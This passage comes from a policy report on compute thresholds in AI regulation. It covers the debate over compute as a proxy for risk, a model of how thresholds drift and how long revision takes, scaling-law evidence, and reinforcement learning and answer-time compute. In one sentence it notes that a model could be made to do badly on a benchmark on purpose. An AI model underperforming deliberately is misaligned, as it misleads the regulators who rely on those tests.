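Heim and Koessler argue that compute should do this first job and little else. They call it "a very crude proxy for risk" because all three links between compute and risk are imperfect. They conclude that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and less final the duties that depend on it should be. A compute threshold can trigger notification, testing and even some precautions, as long as the developer may drop those precautions if they prove unnecessary. The final decision about which safeguards a model needs should rest on tests of what it can do.

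Their argument for compute is comparative. They made a first rough ranking of possible measures, part of which is below.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading it | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
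| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Effective compute is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance with older methods. Using it would remove much of the drift, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

Compute is easy to count and available early, which makes it useful in a legal rule even though it is not the best indicator of risk in this ranking. Because it is available early, a law can require developers to secure a model against theft while they are still training it. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a developer uses without seeing the developer's data or design. Using more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024,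 so universities and most startups could not afford to reach the threshold.

Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same position, describing compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Their agreement is not independent support, since Heim is one of the article's four authors. The article adds a legal use for compute that needs no threshold. A court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm could treat a very large training run as one piece of evidence. This would still work if the significance of a given amount of compute changed a great deal, because experts could explain to the court what the figure meant at the time.

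Both works accept that thresholds will need updating. Pistillo and colleagues cite a working paper in which Charlie Bullock and their coauthor Christoph Winter predict that any well-specified compute rule will probably become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive soon after it takes effect.

### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Better data, further training and new network designs change what a given amount of compute can do. Hooker thinks a new design could make any existing threshold irrelevant, just as earlier expectations became irrelevant when deep networks took over image recognition after 2012.

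Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it seems. Hooker notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But the laws count operations, which also depend on the amount of training text, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's point, but much less strongly than the difference in size does. A later section covers how much released models have changed what a compute figure means.

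The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 was probably both over-inclusive and easy to evade. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already used about six times that much compute, and Hooker reports that it did not appear clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material.

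Hooker accepts fixed thresholds in other fields, including speed limits, blood-alcohol limits and birth weights that call for extra medical care. Hooker attributes their success to the shape of the data: birth weights follow a stable bell curve, whereas the compute used for AI models is heavily skewed and changes quickly. This explanation seems incomplete to me.

A speed limit would work equally well if drivers' speeds were skewed, because it depends on a steady relation between speed and harm. The shape of the distribution matters for a rule that covers the top few percent of cases each year. Hooker would prefer such a rule, based on an index of several measures.

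Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents policymakers with a shorter version of the case. Cohere develops AI models, and Hooker led its research lab at the time, so this too is the same argument from a related source. Its main addition is that models with similar capabilities can pose different risks depending on how they are used. A model that searches a historical archive, for example, poses different risks from a similar one that summarizes hospital notes. The paper compares judging a model by its compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage may go to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere also worries that companies' safety staff will spend their time on speculative dangers in large models rather than on present ones, such as bias and misinformation.

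### Where the two sides disagree

Much of this dispute is about what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler are concerned with large-scale harm from the most capable models, and they say that rules about how people use AI should deal with bias in hiring or education, regardless of the model's compute. The hospital example therefore doesn't count against their filter. Heim and Koessler also agree with Hooker that compute should not be the only indicator of risk.

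They do disagree about some facts, including the pace of change. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and doubted that improvements after the main training run would let a model skip several generations. They wrote this before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) shares Ansari's concern that computation at the time of use can make up for less training. It adds that the gains level off unless researchers do substantial further work, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

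Another factual dispute is about how to count compute. Hooker points out that some models send each input through only a few of their parts, and that the rules don't specify whether to count the training of every part. Heim and Koessler reply that the compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so the exact method hardly matters. Their reply is reasonable for tracking a trend, but less so for a developer just under the threshold, who needs to know which operations count. Clearer guidance could settle this, as Cohere acknowledges.

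The hardest disagreement to settle is about evasion. Heim and Koessler rate compute as difficult to evade because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. They treat better methods as natural progress rather than evasion. But when compute is used as a filter, a dangerous model below the threshold goes untested whether its developer was dodging the law or had found a way to train with less compute. Hooker's objection is strongest here, and it applies even to the modest role that Heim and Koessler give to compute.

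### California's middle position

After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that training compute "should not be used alone" and that, if legislators use it, it may work best as an initial filter. They recommend starting from the law's purpose. A law meant to protect startups can use company size, one meant to prevent misuse can use tests of dangerous abilities, and one concerned with widespread disruption can use the number of users.

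They add practical limits on this principle. A law can't regulate how a developer trains a model if nobody knows until after release whether the law applies. Outsiders also need to be able to check the measure. The report is more cautious than Heim and Koessler on this point, because checking compute may require someone to monitor the developer's computers. It recommends that governments keep the ability both to change the threshold and to replace the measure altogether.

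The report also warns against relying on ordinary measures of company size, because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. California's SB 53, enacted three months later, nevertheless adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. This follows the advice not to use compute alone, but the revenue test only narrows the law's reach. A capability test for models trained with less than 10^26 operations would have widened it to include risky models that the compute threshold misses, and a filter fails when it leaves these out.

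### What would happen to small developers

Defenders also argue that dropping compute thresholds would hurt the small companies that critics often want to protect. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the SB 1047 veto, argues this most directly. If regulators judged every model by its actual dangers, every developer would have to run expensive tests for biological and cyberattack abilities. The largest companies could afford these tests, but many startups could not. Most of the thousands of tests would be on models that nobody had reason to suspect. A compute threshold spares the developers of such models from having to prove that the models are safe.

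This is a good argument against testing everything, but few critics propose that. Hooker's index would also select a small group of models for scrutiny. It would require some measure of each model's performance, but a standard benchmark costs far less than weeks of work by weapons experts. The comparison is therefore between two cheap filters, compute and benchmarks. Compute is available early, but its relationship to capability drifts. A benchmark follows capability more closely, but its result comes only after training, and a developer could make a model do badly on purpose.

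The protection for small developers also weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $7 million by 2031. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Supervising that many models could strain the agencies responsible.

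Transformer proposes raising the threshold slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply. The article deliberately leaves aside the pressure to lower it as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

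## A simple model of drift and revision lag

Whether officials can revise a threshold fast enough depends on how quickly its meaning drifts and how long they take to replace it. The formula below, developed for this report, relates the two. The values used in it are illustrative, not measured.

### How far a figure falls behind

Suppose a legislature wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, and developers need 10^25 FLOP to train such a model at the time of a review. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for that ability falls each year. Let R be the number of years between reviews, and L the number of years from a review's finding until the new threshold takes effect.

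On the day a figure takes effect, the evidence for it is already L years old, because training methods kept improving while officials consulted and drafted. The figure then stays in force for another R years, until the next one replaces it. By its last day the evidence is R + L years old, and the compute needed for the ability has fallen by a factor of g^(R+L). The worst under-reach, in orders of magnitude, is therefore

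(R + L) × log10 g

With g = 3, a review every year and a two-year lag, the worst-case gap is 3 × 0.477 = 1.43 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 27. An ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would then take about 3.7 × 10^23. A new threshold is already too high by a factor of 9 on the day it takes effect. These values assume that revisions overlap, because officials start one every year and each takes two years. If officials wait for one revision to take effect before starting the next, R rises to 2 and the worst-case factor to 81.

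The same sum appears in stock control. *Inventory Basics* (Willems, 2001) describes a firm that orders goods at fixed intervals and waits a fixed time for each delivery. Its opening stock has to cover expected demand over the interval plus the delivery time. Ordering more often shortens the interval but not the delivery time.

Frequent review of a threshold has the same limitation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advises regulators to review thresholds at least every year, and Heim and Koessler suggest at least every couple of months. With g = 3 and a two-year lag, moving from yearly reviews to one every two months cuts the worst factor from 27 to about 11, but no review schedule can bring it below 9.

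If the legislature tolerates an error of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2), R + L can be at most 0.5 / log10 g years. That limit is about 1.05 years at g = 3 and six months at g = 10. A two-year lag exceeds both limits, however often officials hold reviews.

A legislature can also set the threshold lower than today's evidence requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. A tenfold buffer lasts about 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. However, the rule then covers more training runs than it needs to from the first day, which is a minor problem for a duty to notify but a serious one for a ban.

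The proposed agreement would also try to lower g itself by restricting research into better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise predicts that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months, because new methods make a compute threshold less effective. Regulators with more ordinary aims have to take g as given and can change only R and L.

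### Two drifts that call for opposite corrections

Now suppose the legislature wants to cover only the leading models and sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, it will be about 91 times larger after three years. The threshold will then cover models trained with little more than one percent of the compute used in the largest run, so the legislature will have to raise it. The actual growth rate since 2020 has been about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

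*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a regulator using a fixed compute threshold would have more new models to oversee every year through 2028, whereas the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would stay at about 14 to 16 a year.

A third possible aim is to exempt developers who spend less than a certain amount. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, so a threshold with this aim should rise too, but much more slowly.

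| Aim of the rule | Assumed yearly change | Right figure after three years, starting from 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every model with a given ability | Compute needed falls 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Cover models near the frontier | Largest run grows 4.5-fold | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| Cover runs above a given cost | Compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 |

The figures in the first two rows started out equal and now differ by a factor of about 2,500. An official told only to keep the threshold up to date could defend either figure. That instruction is incomplete until the legislature decides what the threshold is for. If the legislature has both aims, it needs two figures, and the gap between them will grow every year.

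Both drifts come from improvements in efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show that any such improvement has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead in absolute terms. They infer that dangerous abilities will tend to appear first in the biggest spenders' models and spread to others afterwards. A threshold that rises with the frontier covers the first appearance of an ability but misses its spread, because the threshold would have to fall to cover that.

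A fixed threshold can also weaken scrutiny of the models it covers. *Certified Safe* (2024) considers a scheme requiring developers to get official approval for models above 10^26 FLOP, and warns that approvals could become slower and less reliable as more firms need them.

Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU AI Act reflects a misunderstanding when it lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to amend its threshold of 10^25 operations. More efficient hardware makes that many operations cheaper, but it doesn't make a model trained with them more capable. It could justify raising the threshold if too many developers can now afford to reach it, but not lowering it.

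They also point out that the danger from a given level of ability can change. If defenses against cyberattacks improve, a model needs more ability to do the same damage, and the threshold can come down more slowly than g implies. Suppose that, with training methods held constant, better defenses double the compute needed for a dangerous model each year. With g = 3, the net drift is a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5 a year, and after three years the old threshold is too high by a factor of 3.4 instead of 27. If defenses improve faster than training methods do, the correct threshold rises.

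### Steady drift and uncertain drift

If g were known and constant, a legislature could write the drift into the law as a schedule and would not need to revise it later. The threshold could be 10^25 in the first year, 3.3 × 10^24 in the second, 1.1 × 10^24 in the third and so on. A threshold aimed at the frontier could rise on a schedule too. Drift alone is therefore a weak objection to using a compute threshold.

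However, a schedule is only as accurate as its estimate of g. Over three years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 8 if g = 2 and by a factor of 125 if g = 5. A legislature that knows only that g is between 2 and 5 might base its schedule on about 3.2, and after three years the scheduled figure could be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction. The real uncertainty appears to be much greater. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

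Fluctuation around a known average is easier to handle than an error in the average itself. In Willems's stock model, demand varies from day to day around a known mean, and the firm keeps a safety margin proportional to the square root of the wait, R + L. Quadrupling the wait only doubles the margin needed, because days of high and low demand partly cancel out. An error in the average grows in proportion to the wait. If officials underestimate the yearly drift by 0.2 orders of magnitude, their estimate is off by 0.2 orders of magnitude after one year and 0.8 after four.

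What a revisable threshold needs, then, is a limit on how fast things can change. If τ is the error the legislature will tolerate, in orders of magnitude, the formula can be turned around to give that limit:

g ≤ 10^(τ / (R + L))

If the figure is fixed and R + L = 3 years, g can be at most about 1.47 for a tolerance of half an order of magnitude, or 2.15 for a whole order. If the figure instead follows a schedule based on an assumed g, the same limits apply to the factor by which the true g differs from the assumed one, in either direction.

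This is a much weaker demand than a scaling law. Officials don't have to know why the compute requirement falls, whether error follows a power law, or whether progress is equally fast every year. But they do need good reason to believe that progress will stay below the limit until the next figure takes effect, and that prediction could be wrong. Defenders of thresholds who rely on revision therefore still need some regularity to hold.

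Machine learning research has reached a similar result for a different problem. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a program that sorts a stream of examples while the correct way of sorting them gradually changes. The program learns the right answer after each guess. The paper summarizes earlier proofs that some method can keep the error rate down to ε if the drift per step is below roughly ε²/d, where d measures how complicated the sorting rule may be. For some kinds of rule, no method can do so once the drift is much faster. Halving the tolerated error rate therefore requires the drift to be about four times slower.

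Unlike this program, regulators are not given the right answer for models they have not tested. If a threshold has drifted too high, capable models fall below it and are exempt from the reports and tests that would reveal the problem. The proposed international agreement on superintelligence tries to deal with this by monitoring training runs from 10^22 FLOP upward, a hundredth of the size it would ban, so that its officials can track algorithmic progress.

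Past rates also give only an uncertain estimate of the limit. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 6 points a year at the frontier for models without reasoning training, and by 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A trend in this field can therefore more than double its pace, although the index does not measure g because it reflects bigger training runs as well as better methods.

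The formula leaves out a difficulty raised in a joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. If better pre-training (the initial training on a mass of text) were the only change, they write, periodic updates to the threshold could deal with it. But developers now also spend compute on generating training data, on separate models that grade answers, and on the large models used in distillation. Many rules leave some of this out of the count. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3 percent of the compute. When the count omits most of the compute behind a model, officials may have to change what they count, not just the threshold.

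### A sudden jump

The formula treats progress as smooth, but some of it has come in large steps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs, the standard design for language until about 2017, and small Transformers, which replaced them. The Transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the researchers estimate a factor of 77. They attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they can reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. These estimates extrapolate from small experiments to far larger models, so the exact figures are uncertain. Reasoning models brought a more recent step. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic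 improvement from reasoning models* puts the early gain at roughly tenfold on three tests of science and mathematics.

A jump that cuts the compute requirement by a factor of J adds log10 J to the worst under-reach:

(R + L) × log10 g + log10 J

With the earlier values and J = 10, the total is 2.43 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 270. If the legislature tolerates half an order of magnitude, a jump by a factor of more than about 3.2 exceeds that limit on the day it happens, even if g is otherwise 1 and the figure was correct the day before.

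*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search of 37 technological trends that found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of earlier progress at once. These figures can't be used to estimate how often a legislature should expect such jumps, in AI or in technology generally, because AI Impacts (2019), which ran the search, deliberately looked for cases where it suspected a jump.

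A jump may at least come with some warning. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, so companies already above the threshold would probably see a jump first and could report it. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that an improvement worth a factor of 77 in a large model may be worth much less in a small one, in which case the compute needed for a more modest ability would fall by less.

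A warning does not change the threshold, though. With yearly reviews and a two-year lag, the old threshold stays in force for two to three years after a jump, depending on how soon the next review comes. During that time the European Commission could still classify individual models, but in California a newly dangerous model below the threshold would stay outside the law until the legislature amended it.

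## What scaling experiments show about stability

The model of drift and delay assumes that training methods keep improving while the legal compute threshold stays the same. Scaling experiments hold the method fixed, so they test the relation between compute and error under the conditions where it is probably most stable.

### The fits of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Error fell as a power of each of three quantities as long as the others were plentiful, with exponents of 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for compute. The compute trend held over about eight orders of magnitude. The slopes are so shallow that halving the error takes roughly 10,000 times as many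 parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which attributes the result's influence to the range over which the trend holds. That range lets developers use small training runs to predict the error of much larger ones.

Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on error. The constants in front of the power laws were less stable, because they depended on how the researchers split text into tokens, and so "do not have a fundamental meaning". This is partly a matter of units, since error per token changes when the tokens get longer. But it also means that one laboratory's error can't be compared directly with another's, which is one reason a law could not simply limit error instead of compute.

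In the paper, the best model size for a given compute budget grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. First they took the lowest error that any run had reached at each amount of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the best model size within each. Finally they fitted one formula to all the runs:

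L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how the best model size grows with compute. Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more data could outperform a larger one for about the same compute. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. A compute threshold would have treated the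 two models alike.

### Why the two fits disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, regardless of length. Later work found that this explained little of the difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one, and most of Kaplan's models were small. When Pearce and Song simulated training runs at Kaplan's model sizes with a corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, excluding embedding parameters, they got an exponent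 of 0.78. With Hoffmann's original coefficients they got 0.74, almost exactly Kaplan's figure.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, retrained the models instead. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected one thing at a time, in over 900 runs. Their starting exponent was close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed in each step).

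| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Operations in the network's last layer also counted | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up (the cautious first phase of training) for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Training settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Parameter counting explains only part of the gap here, so Pearce and Song's explanation is probably incomplete. But both studies get results close to Hoffmann's, and both trace the error to choices that distort small models much more than large ones. The underlying regularity was stable, but researchers had measured it badly, and for two years developers built models that were too large for their data.

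Hoffmann's third fit also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they refitted the formula using the positions and colors of about 240 points on a published chart. The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the team's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. The faulty coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's budget, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

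Under the corrected formula, the removable part of the error is about 0.18 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla. A model with Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters would have matched Gopher's error with about half of Gopher's compute. In the formula, this saving comes entirely from the better balance, with the same kind of network, text and chips. The corrected calculation would therefore have made a compute threshold set in Gopher's day out of date by a factor of two.

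Some mistakes matter less. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, yet the fitted law barely changed whichever count they used. When they deliberately multiplied all the counts by the same number, the constant A changed but the exponent did not, just as with a uniformly better training method. Adding the same number to every count did change the exponent, because it affects small models proportionally more. Kaplan's omission of the embedding parameters was roughly this second kind of error.

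### What ten times the compute does to error

With Kaplan's exponent, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11 percent. Kaplan's formula sets no minimum error, so this reduction applies to the whole error, although Kaplan et al. acknowledge that the curve must flatten eventually.

In the Hoffmann formula, only the error above the floor E shrinks. If a developer divides compute well between model size and data, this error falls as compute to the power −αβ / (α + β), which is −0.178 with the corrected coefficients. Ten times the compute therefore cuts it by 34 percent (30 percent with the original coefficients). For Chinchilla, the error above the floor would fall from 0.157 to 0.104, but the total error would fall by less than 3 percent, from about 1.97 to 1.92.

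The American compute threshold is ten times the European one. That tenfold increase can appear as a 3, 11 or 34 percent fall in error, depending on the formula and on which part of the error is reported. None of these percentages shows how much more a model can do.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Hoffmann's largest test, Chinchilla, used about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The European threshold is 17 times higher and the American one 170 times higher, so applying this fit to either means extrapolating. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature at the upper end of their data and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

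Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. Whether they saw a usable law depended mostly on how carefully they tuned the training settings. With 4 or 16 trial settings for each model size they saw none, with 64 a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Even with 256, the curves were reliable only over about a tenfold range of model sizes. Fits to different samples of the same runs agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the floor.

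The formula is also still under revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's version with a new one that combines features of his and Kaplan's. When fitted to a full grid of training runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate on the most distant predictions. When fitted to a restricted set of runs, Hoffmann's formula had about six times the error of the new one. Hoffmann's formula fitted the available data well in both cases, so a good fit is weak evidence that a formula will predict accurately.

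*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that curves fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict other ratios poorly. On average, Hoffmann's formula then accounted for 78 percent of the variation in error at other ratios, and Kaplan's for 50 percent. Developers use very different ratios. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

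### From error to performance on tasks

A legislature cares about what models can do, and that scales much less regularly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that, as error fell, performance followed a simple curve on 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

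The 61 percent of tasks counted as irregular include those on which performance jumps late, even though larger models do get better at them. These tasks may worry regulators most, since tests on smaller models give no warning of the jump. The count is based on one set of experiments and one family of curves, and the three researchers accept that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

Their other findings are harder to explain away. When they compared models trained on two collections of text, changing the text used to measure error could reverse which collection seemed better for a task. They also compared two research teams' results on the same tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, with differences between the teams' setups as small as the number of answer choices.

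Other researchers are more optimistic. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance averaged over many domains also changes smoothly, while individual tasks improve, level off or decline. The average is of little help for a law about biological weapons or cyberattacks, because such a law concerns a few particular abilities.

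Stable scaling seems to depend most on the training data. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same error have much the same abilities, even if their size and design differ, as long as they learned from the same text. A check on several easy tasks agreed with this. When the text differs, the finding no longer holds, and Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments then have limited ability to predict large models. This may explain why other work, cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), found that models with nearly identical error can differ substantially on tasks. Competing developers do not share a training set, so a regulator comparing their models cannot assume that the same error means similar abilities.

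### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

The legal totals also include operations from reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the count should exclude such later stages of training, partly because scaling laws existed only for pre-training. Researchers have since begun to develop scaling laws for them.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on controlled experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They measured the share of problems a model solved, R, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

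R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

This curve is very different from a power law. With B = 2, close to one of the fitted values, going from C_mid to ten times C_mid raises the gain from 50 to 99 percent of its maximum. Another tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point. In pre-training, each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining error. A legal rule that counts both kinds of operations in one total treats them as interchangeable, although their effects follow different curves.

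The ceiling also depends on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase several times the 0.02 margin of error that Khatri and colleagues found by repeating a run. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. The researchers could predict each curve once they had settled on a stable method, but the curve applied only to that method.

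Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on problems like those in the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and one that rises forever fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well and diverged only afterwards, so a nearby ceiling could not be predicted from the early data.

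The same study shows how much depends on computation at answer time. Before reinforcement learning, one model solved 3.8 percent of the problems in a puzzle task called BoxNet with a single attempt, and 34.0 percent when it had 1,024 attempts. Its training compute was the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning raised the two figures to 9.9 and 51.0 percent. In mathematics, however, it often improved the single attempt while reducing the share of problems solved within 1,024. Whether training had made a model more capable then depended on how many tries the user could afford. (A problem counts as solved here if any attempt succeeds, so in practice someone also has to recognize the right answer.)

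In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate how far computation at answer time can replace training. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount corresponds to a reduction by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The first estimate matches the hundredfold reduction in Ansari's illustration, but each answer then costs much more to produce. They caution that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such reductions.

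### The link that a threshold uses

The relation between pre-training compute and error comes closest to a law. It has held over many orders of magnitude of compute, after several mistakes were corrected, and when independent teams retrained the models. But each experiment establishes it for only one combination of network design, data and training procedure. A fit to one combination is no evidence that its coefficients will hold for another, and the change from Gopher's split of compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's shows that even a modest revision can matter.

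A compute threshold relies only on the claim that a competent developer who uses more compute on the same recipe gets a lower error. This is much safer than a claim about the exact scaling exponent, which legislators don't need. But it applies only to models built with the same recipe, while a legal threshold compares models from different companies and years. Two models on opposite sides of 10^26 operations may lie on different scaling curves, and the one trained with less compute may have the lower error.

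These experiments also don't connect error to danger. The closest they come to testing harm is Hoffmann and colleagues' check for toxic language, such as insults and threats, in 25,000 samples of Chinchilla's text. The average toxicity score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference despite Chinchilla's lower error. Toxic language is far from the harms that frontier laws address, and the check didn't measure whether a better model gives better help with a weapon. A regulator has to test the models that developers release to learn that, and to learn whether 10^26 operations still produce the same abilities as when a legislature chose the figure.

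## How released models have changed what a compute figure means

Scaling experiments keep the training method fixed, but companies change theirs with almost every release. Data on released models are therefore the best evidence of how much the meaning of 10^25 or 10^26 operations has changed since legislatures adopted those figures. This evidence is observational because researchers did not choose which models companies built. Researchers also often have to guess how much compute a company used.

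### How fast the compute requirement falls

How much a threshold aimed at a given ability drifts depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for that ability falls each year. The older standard value is 3, from a 2024 paper by Epoch AI researchers and others on language models released between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models. Newer estimates range from about 1.6 to 60, largely because researchers measure different things.

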